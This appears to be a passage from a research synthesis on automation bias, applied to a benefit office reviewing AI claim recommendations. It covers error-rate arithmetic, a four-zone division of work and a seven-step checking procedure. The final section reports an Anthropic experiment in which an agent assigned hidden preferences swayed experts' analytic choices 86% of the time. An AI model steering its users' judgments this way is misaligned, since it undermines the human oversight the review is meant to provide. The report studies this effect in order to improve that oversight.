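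The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others.

The doctors' own treatment choices helped make the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. To notice this, a doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

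In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer for both was zero. A doctor who treats almost everyone in a group sees few untreated patients to compare them with, so a useless drug can seem to work.

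Only the first experiment measured how reliable the doctors thought the AI was, and this did not predict how much they followed its labels. The doctors had no patient histories and no information about whether anyone had tested the AI, and Vinas and colleagues think the doctors probably assumed it was validated. Following the labels is a reasonable way to start in that position, but it is worrying that 60 results did so little to correct it.

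Benefit officials could make a similar mistake. If they refuse most claims that the system marks as doubtful, and few of those claimants appeal, the system will appear to have been right. Someone would have to check a sample of the refused claims in full to find out whether it was.

### How far expertise protects

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They may have been better at resisting wrong suggestions, or they may simply have known more of the answers. Telling these explanations apart requires a baseline that measures how often each group is right without AI.

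The eardrum study has that baseline. On the three photographs where the AI was wrong, doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% correct without it to 36% with it, and medical students fell from 35% to 17%. The experienced doctors' drop was no smaller in percentage points (20, compared with 18 for the students), but they lost about a third of their correct answers, while the students lost about half. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced people more often.

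Experience protected readers from AI errors much more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

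Small samples are a problem throughout this research. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists saw AI advice that was sometimes off by one grade. When they saw the advice first, the two least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), and the two most experienced did so in 18 of 60 (30.0%).

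Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found the widest gap. When an AI tool gave wrong advice, clinicians still in training made no correct decisions about possible autism, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. But the reported percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, and these concerned only two children.

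Larger and broader samples give less support to the idea that experience helps reviewers catch AI errors. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* covers 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools did not reliably predict who would do better or worse with AI assistance. This result combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't rule out that any of these factors helps radiologists catch errors. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* provides more direct evidence on mistakes. Radiologists reading mammograms had a 72% chance of a wrong diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and diagnostic errors did not differ significantly with experience of the task or of AI tools.

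Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The effect was significant for teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or rated their technological skills highly, but not for their older, less qualified or less confident colleagues. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, so this is weak evidence that technical confidence makes people worse at checking AI. It is stronger support for including confident staff in the test.

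These studies suggest that knowledge of the subject helps reviewers catch errors, but that job title and years of service are poor measures of that knowledge. In the Vinas experiments, doctors with an average of more than ten years in practice behaved much as members of the public had in the same team's earlier experiments, perhaps because medical experience gave them no special knowledge of an invented drug. A senior benefit official may likewise have no special knowledge of a new kind of claim.

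### What simulated tasks can and can't show

Nearly all these figures come from simulations in which the AI is wrong far more often than an office would tolerate. The AI was wrong on 14% of the eardrum photographs, 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and 47% of the cases that Taib and colleagues used. Researchers set the error rate this high because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to collect enough errors.

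Whether review seems worthwhile depends heavily on the system's error rate. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *f* the false override rate and *c* the catch rate. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of correct final decisions is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. The benefit official's review slightly lowers accuracy when the system is right on 90% of claims. In a test where half the recommendations are wrong, the same official would get 67.5% right, which looks like a large improvement on the system's 50%.

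An office can correct for this with the formula, provided the two rates stay the same when errors become rarer, but they may not. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers are more likely to miss a cancer when cancer is less common. If the same is true of AI errors, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them at work than in tests. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also warns that adding cancers to a reading list may change how readily radiologists flag an image, without their noticing.

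Invented systems introduce a different uncertainty because participants have no record of the AI's successes and failures. With a real system, a benefit official might learn within a few months that it misreads dismissal letters, but could also become complacent. The errors in these studies may also be unrealistic, although Goulas and colleagues checked theirs against ChatGPT-4o's grading mistakes, and Taib and colleagues used a real product's errors.

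Mistakes in simulated cases harm nobody. The Greek teachers' marks affected no student, and their reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but queues, interruptions and supervisors who want quick decisions might make them less careful, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Results from real use are more encouraging about AI assistance overall. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial of mammography screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez rates the evidence that wrong suggestions cause harm as much weaker, because it comes from small or limited studies. Still, a good system can raise the number of cancers found while its users miss many of its mistakes, just as participants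 in the eardrum study improved overall but got worse on three photographs.

Reviewers at work don't always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that one screening programme recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged only by AI.

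Simulations are therefore better for comparing groups than for predicting how many errors reviewers will catch in ordinary work. If the same kind of officials review the same claims under the same conditions, a difference between those with and without the AI, or between trained and untrained groups, is still informative. Pesapane and colleagues similarly present their experiment as a demonstration of how wrong advice affects radiologists, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

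The benefit office can make its test more realistic by using its own system's past errors at close to their normal frequency, but this takes time. If the system is wrong on 10% of claims, an official must review 400 claims to encounter 40 errors, which would take about 133 hours at 20 minutes per claim. Twenty officials reviewing 40 claims each would encounter 80 errors in total, and each official would finish in under two working days. The office would then have a usable average miss rate before training begins, but with only four errors per official, it would learn very little about any individual.

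## Deciding how much scrutiny a recommendation needs

Once the benefit office has measured its officials' catch rate and false override rate, it can work out which claims they should check. Giving every recommendation the same scrutiny wastes time and adds errors on some kinds of claim.

### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. For a yes-or-no decision, two kinds of error remain after review. The official accepts some wrong recommendations, which make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all claims, and rejects some right ones, which make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

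*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review it would be *e*. Review helps if it brings the error rate below *e*, which simplifies to

*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*)

The left side is the share of claims where the official corrects an error, and the right side is the share where they introduce one.

A more accurate system makes this condition harder to meet, because it leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overturn by mistake. The table applies the official's rates from the earlier example to 1,000 claims from two systems.

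| | System wrong on 10% | System wrong on 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors without review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the official corrects (*c* = 40%) | 40 | 4 |
| Errors the official adds (*f* = 5%) | 45 | 49.5 |
| Errors after review | 105 | 55.5 |
| False override rate needed for review to help, if *c* stays at 40% | below 4.4% | below 0.4% |

With the better system, the official's review increases the number of errors from 10 to about 56. Even someone who caught all 10 errors would reduce the total only if they rejected fewer than 10 of the 990 correct recommendations. For review to reduce errors, the catch rate has to be more than 9 times the false override rate when the system errs on 10% of claims, and more than 99 times when it errs on 1%.

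If officials learn to trust a better system, they will overturn fewer correct recommendations, but they will probably catch fewer wrong ones too.

The office can also use the condition to choose which claims to review. Review reduces errors when the system's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 11% for this official. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims involve a dispute about why the job ended, and the system gets 60 of those wrong (30%) and 40 of the other 800 (5%). The office makes 105 errors if the official reviews every claim, but 83 if the official reviews only the disputed ones, which are a fifth as many to read.

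These calculations treat all errors as equally bad. If the office instead considers a wrong refusal three times as harmful as a wrong payment, reviewing recommended refusals is worthwhile when more than 4% of them are wrong, while reviewing recommended payments is worthwhile only when more than 27% are.

### Four zones for dividing the work

In response to Qazi and colleagues' trial of doctors who received faulty AI advice, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a framework for dividing work between a person and an AI. The division depends on which of them is more accurate and on how far their errors fall on different cases.

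To see why complementarity matters, suppose an official working alone and the system each get 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong. If these are the same 100 claims, the two never disagree, and comparing their answers reveals none of the errors. If they are different claims, the two disagree on 200, which include every error. Someone who could always tell which answer was right would then make no errors.

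*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. If the human's and the AI's errors overlap too much, no rule for combining their answers, even one that uses each side's confidence, can beat the more accurate side. The paper's simple formula for how much overlap is too much applies only when both sides do little better than guessing, so an office couldn't use it for a system that is right 90% of the time. The argument also leaves out discussions that produce an answer neither side started with.

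The framework has four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. A benefit office might apply them like this:

| Zone | A claim it might suit | What the official does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-dominant | A worker resigned after months of unpaid wages, and the claim turns on whether they had good reason | Decides without the system, which may have only the employer's form to go on |
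| AI-dominant | The office must add up payroll records to set the weekly amount | Lets the result stand, while a colleague checks a random sample |
| Hybrid review | The system handles dates and earnings well but sometimes misreads why a job ended | Accepts the figures and checks the reason against the letters in the file |
| Disagreement resolution | Officials and the system are about equally accurate on misconduct claims but make different mistakes | Decides before seeing the recommendation, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement |

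Disagreement resolution takes the most work because the official has to decide every claim from scratch. If the official and the system are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 claims and they will disagree on about 180. If a senior official settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, about 46 errors will remain. Settling them by coin toss would leave about 100, as many as the official or the system would make alone.

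If the system were wrong on only 1% of claims, it would be right in about 99 of 108 disagreements. The senior official would then have to settle more than 92% of them correctly to do better than always following the system. These claims would probably belong in the AI-dominant zone, so the office needs to reconsider its zones whenever the software changes. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024), an earlier framework for reallocating tasks as AI improves, likewise identifies a "zone of uncertainty" where it is hardest to decide who does what.

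### Knowing which zone a claim is in

The weakness of the four zones is that an official reviewing a claim rarely knows how accurate the system is on similar claims, or how accurate they are themselves. In the example above, the system is right on 90% of claims overall but only 70% of disputed ones. An official who knows only the 90% figure will trust the system too much on the disputed claims, which are the ones that need checking.

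People who are weak at a task may also be weak at judging how much scrutiny an AI's recommendations need. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including two in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If this hypothesis is right, the framework works best for reviewers who are already good at the task and so need it least. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary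 of an essay in the medical journal JAMA, also warns that clinicians are sometimes unreliable judges of when to trust a model.

Overall performance figures can also mislead the people who choose the system. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes SA-ROC, a method that shows when clinicians can trust an AI result and marks a "Gray Zone" that needs human review. Researchers applied it to two cancer-screening algorithms and found that the one with better performance metrics was less safe under the strictest safety requirements.

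The office is therefore better placed than individual officials to assign claims to zones, because it can compare the system's answers with officials' unaided answers on old claims of each type. But if it uses many types, it will have too little data on each. The 80 errors in the test described earlier, divided among eight types, would leave ten per type, too few to tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%. Starting with two or three broad types would be more realistic.

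### Radiologists who gained nothing from a more accurate AI

Even if reviewers know that an AI system is accurate, they may not combine its predictions with their own judgment correctly. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI system's estimated probability that a condition was present, and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

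The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their estimates did move closer to the AI's, narrowing the gap by 18%. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

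Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gain to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the model that best fitted their answers, they gave it a weight of 0.26 and their own information a weight of 0.87. Ideal reasoning would give both a weight of 1. These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so an AI result that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8. This mistake alone would still leave radiologists better off than having no AI, because they would adjust their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough.

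The second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A benefit official could make the same mistake. Suppose the official reads the employer's form and is 90% sure that the worker resigned, while the system's estimate, based on the whole file, is 60%. The form alone should have put the system's estimate near 90%, so the lower figure suggests that something else in the file points to dismissal. An official who treats the two estimates as independent would miss this. If only 40% of claimants resign, they would take the 60% as further evidence of resignation and become more confident, when they should read the rest of the file.

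The researchers estimated that in about a fifth of readings, the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist one way, but treating it as independent evidence would have moved them the other way. Seeing the prediction made performance worse on those readings. Across all readings, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case. When the AI was confident, it usually did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction, but when it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing the prediction. Seeing it also slowed radiologists by about 4%. For the condition the researchers analysed in most detail, the best arrangement sent most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. Even if missing the condition was very harmful, radiologists handled only about half the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction.

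Better training could change this result. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, it would have been best to show them the AI's prediction on many more cases. Before starting, they saw information about the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its output, but this was evidently not enough preparation.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) tested this kind of split directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and let them search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with a score of 70% were true.

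In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment clearly helped. When the AI was more confident, with a probability below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better to follow it. In the second stage, new participants worked under five arrangements, some of which let the AI decide the statements where its probability was outside roughly the 33% to 69% range.

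| Who decides | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's assessment of each statement | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, seeing only a low, middle or high probability | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people seeing its probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so the best split was more accurate than both the AI and the people. But an assessment near 50% gives a person little information, and on the statements left to people, showing them the AI's probability raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

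The participants also gave the AI too little influence, but mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. They suggest that professionals such as radiologists may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their abilities but trust the advice. If officials reject too many correct recommendations, their office should therefore find out whether they are overconfident or distrust the system before telling them to trust it more.

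The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, the newer model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. By the same calculation, people would raise GPT-4o's accuracy slightly, from 73.3% to 74.1%. So as the AI improves, human review goes from slightly raising accuracy to lowering it, as in the benefit office's arithmetic.

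The best split with the newer model would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, and reach 86.7% accuracy, barely above the AI alone. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

A benefit office would need similarly well-calibrated scores to copy this arrangement. If its system misread dismissal letters but reported 95% confidence, those claims would bypass the official's review. The office would first have to compare the scores with the outcomes of old claims, then keep checking a sample of the high-confidence decisions.

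### Results from hundreds of other experiments

The two experiments fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

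When people working alone were more accurate than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). These findings support the four-zone framework's use of relative accuracy.

In an update to their earlier analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The earlier analysis had given some reason to hope that this loss would disappear with newer systems, because it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

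The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers but remains statistically significant. AI agents searched for and selected the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a small sample of their work. The comparison also sets a high bar, because an office has to choose between its officials and its system before it knows which will do better.

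These averages suggest that if officials at the benefit office now decide claims unaided, giving them a good system will probably help. If the alternative is to let an accurate system decide, adding a reviewer may well do harm. According to Medical Economics, the JAMA essay likewise argues that, in medicine, people who try to correct a consistently better AI are likely to make its results worse.

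Some evidence favours closer cooperation. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, in which teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician and the AI alone less often than expected. But teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one side handed its work to the other. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This division of work resembles the hybrid zone, in which the official accepts the system's figures and checks only the reason the job ended. However, the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided tasks may have differed in other ways.

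### When a person has to decide every claim

The office may not be free to let the system decide alone. Under UK law, a refusal without meaningful human involvement triggers the safeguards for solely automated decisions, and the office may also want a person to answer for each refusal. It could automatically approve payments that the system recommends with high confidence and send every refusal to an official. This also suits an office that considers wrong refusals more harmful than wrong payments, because reviewing refusals is then worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

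If officials must decide every claim, hiding the recommendation is not necessarily safer. The fact-checkers were right 3.5 percentage points more often when they saw the AI's probability, although they still did worse than the AI alone. Showing three levels of probability worked about as well as showing the exact figure, so a simple display may be enough. The office can still vary how much work each claim gets, for example by allowing 30 minutes for a disputed dismissal and five for a routine payment.

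## Teaching a procedure for judging a single recommendation

An office that allows 30 minutes for a disputed dismissal still has to teach its officials how to use them. Advice on checking AI recommendations tends to draw on the same seven steps:

1. Record your own judgment.
2. Read the recommendation.
3. Check its claims against the source evidence.
4. Look for a reason it could be wrong.
5. Name an alternative.
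6. Decide.
7. Record why.

Some of these steps are older than AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where it included checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

### One claim through the seven steps

The official opens the warehouse worker's file with the recommendation hidden. The employer's form gives the reason as resignation and nothing on the next few pages contradicts it, so the official writes "refuse, fairly sure". The official now has a judgment to compare with the recommendation, made before the recommendation could influence it. Experienced people need this step too, because they may not notice the influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years'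 experience saw listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced undergraduates, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. Recording a judgment is also the most laborious step, since the official has to do much of the work that the system was supposed to save.

The official then sees the recommendation, which is to refuse the claim because the claimant resigned on 3 March. The official breaks it into statements that can be checked against documents, which takes a minute or two. The official still needs to check them despite agreeing with the system, because both may have relied on the same form, in which case their agreement adds very little evidence.

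Next, the official checks the claims against the file. The form gives resignation as the reason, so the recommendation passes this check. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, a researcher who uses AI to review papers has to check both whether the cited papers support the system's claims and whether the system overlooked conflicting evidence. Tracing each claim to its source catches only unsupported claims. It can take a long time in a thick file, and it would not have found the dismissal letter.

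The official looks for a reason the recommendation could be wrong. If the employer had dismissed the worker, the file would probably contain a letter or a final payslip with notice pay. The official checks for both and finds the letter on page 40.

People may need a push to argue with an AI system. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in arguing with something that wouldn't change its mind. These questions had no right answer, so the experiments don't show that arguing back catches errors. An official who has to look for a fault may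 also "find" one in a sound recommendation.

The official then names the best alternative explanation, that the employer ended the contract and filled in the form wrongly. Naming it makes the official test both accounts against the same documents. The employer's letter is dated 1 March, two days before the supposed resignation, and ends the contract on the employer's initiative, which counts against the idea that it merely confirmed a resignation. This step is quick when only two accounts are plausible and slower when there are many, as with a disputed weekly amount.

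The official decides to pay the claim and works out how much. Finally, the official writes down why: "The form gives resignation as the reason, but the employer's letter of 1 March (page 40) ends the contract." A colleague can check that sentence in a minute, and several like it would show that the system misreads dismissals. Officials should also write a line when they accept a recommendation, so that overriding isn't the only choice that takes extra work.

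If the procedure takes 30 minutes per claim, applying it to the 200 disputed claims in every 1,000 would take 100 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000.

The procedure must also let officials accept a sound recommendation. In the next file, the official looks for a dismissal letter, finds no evidence of a dismissal and upholds the refusal. If the seven steps raised the official's catch rate from 40% to 60% but raised the false override rate from 5% to 8%, errors per 1,000 claims would rise from 105 to 112.

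### Advice and evidence

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) advises people to note which way they lean before prompting an AI agent, ask it for the best argument for the other side, and record which alternatives they checked themselves. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests instructing the agent to point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Both responded to an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, and neither tested whether the advice works.

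Medical checklists and time-outs have more evidence behind them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which steps that made doctors think at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand. But those studies were about diagnosis in general, not the review of AI recommendations.

Experiments with AI have mostly tested single steps of a procedure, and the software usually made people carry them out. An official who learned the procedure on a course can skip steps when the queue is long. The experiments therefore show the effect of a step when people follow it, which is probably larger than the effect of teaching it on a course.

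### An early result in favour of cognitive forcing

Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to make meals healthier. For each photographed meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap and gave figures to support it. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended removing a different one.

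Some participants saw the recommendation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Recommendation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
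| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong answer when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy participants lost by seeing the AI's recommendation.

Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals, which suggests that it also made participants less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that participants were right on roughly 72% of those meals if they saw the AI's recommendation immediately, and on 67% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues did not report this comparison, and the gap may be due to chance. But if it is real, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with a system that was wrong only 10% of the time.

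The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to think that judging first works better than a 30-second wait, which would cost the benefit office far less. The experiment also didn't test step four, because none of the designs asked participants to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* appears to credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that having to do this makes people rely less on wrong suggestions.

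Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Participants who trusted the AI more or liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an office that picks the procedure its officials enjoy most could pick a weak one.

Some people may also benefit more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of participants who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The second increase was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, so this is weak evidence that the procedure would fail with officials who enjoy effortful thinking less.

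### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

A more recent experiment tested judging first in medicine, using an AI that got steadily worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw its recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half listened, recorded a judgment and their confidence in it, and could revise both after seeing the recommendation.

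The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI was right on fewer in each block.

| Block | AI right | Participants' final answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 81% right, so less accurate than the AI |
| 2 | 60% | More accurate than the AI, but less accurate than people without it |
| 3 | 50% | More accurate than the AI, but less accurate than people without it |
| 4 | 0% | 58% right: 65% for those who saw the AI first and 52% for those who judged first |

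Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that judging first would help participants override wrong recommendations. It made no significant difference to accuracy over all 40 recordings. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who judged first caught 52% of the errors, while those who didn't caught 65%.

The results suggest that judging first did not provide the expected protection, but they don't establish that it does harm. They varied widely within each group, and a gap this large between two groups of 24 would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

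Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants (three people in each group) reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline (42% of those who saw the AI first and 33% of those who judged first). Recording their own answers first therefore did not noticeably help people spot the decline.

The paper calls the participants physicians, but 37.5% were medical students in their final year and another 40% were doctors still in specialist training. Experience made no difference to the results, though only 11 participants were experienced doctors. All the participants worked in a laboratory, with no patient to examine and little clinical information beyond age group and sex.

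The last block's results need particular caution because the researchers deliberately paired each recording with an image of a different heart sound, as a further sign that the system was malfunctioning. The mismatch may have confused people or made them less confident, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the wrong recommendations. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed. Real systems may fail less dramatically, and perhaps less noticeably.

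### Why a correct first judgment may not survive

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants who judged first always saw a recommendation that contradicted their answer if it was right and matched it if it was wrong. Their first judgments were as accurate as in earlier blocks, yet only 52% of their final answers were right. The recommendations must have led some participants to abandon correct answers they had already recorded.

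Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first judgments had fallen significantly by the third block, although those judgments were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The researchers think the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have encouraged participants to doubt themselves first, but they call this interpretation tentative.

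Deferring to the AI would have been sensible if the advertised figure were still true. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI will be right about six times out of seven. But the number of disagreements should have worried the doctor. At those accuracy rates, they would disagree on about two in every ten recordings, but in the last block the doctor would have disagreed with the AI on eight.

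This suggests that the benefit office could teach officials to count their disagreements with the system and, if the number rises sharply, to tell someone before deferring to it again. Officials can do this if they record their own judgments first. The count won't show whether the official or the system is at fault, but a sharp rise would give them a reason to find out. Nobody in the heart-sound experiment received this instruction, so its value is unknown.

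The type of evidence may also explain why forcing people to judge first helped with meals but not with heart sounds. Someone who doubted the AI's choice of ingredient could look at the plate and see the one it had missed, while a doctor unsure about a murmur could only replay the same recording. If so, judging first helps when people can settle a disagreement by looking at something, and much less when they can only ask themselves whether they are sure. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their participants, the explanations they received and much else.

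The warehouse worker's claim is more like the meals, because the letter is enough to decide it. An official should therefore record the evidence along with the verdict. "Pay, because of the letter on page 40" is easier to defend against a confident recommendation than "pay, fairly sure".

Even if judging first doesn't improve decisions, it may help officials keep their skills. Schlicker and colleagues suggest this for doctors but did not test it. If judging first does preserve skills, it would partly address Bainbridge's worry about lost practice.

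### When every option is defensible

Unlike the questions in the meals and heart-sound tasks, some parts of a benefit decision have no right answer. For example, two competent officials may disagree, without either making an error, about whether unpaid wages gave a worker good reason to resign.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied decisions of this kind at Anthropic. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used the company's Claude Code agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how well an advisory programme worked and recommend whether to expand it to all farms or end it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the study as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

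The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. For example, participants could measure yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each participant, the researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option and was supposed to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the researchers had assigned the agent a preference.

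They chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This means an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

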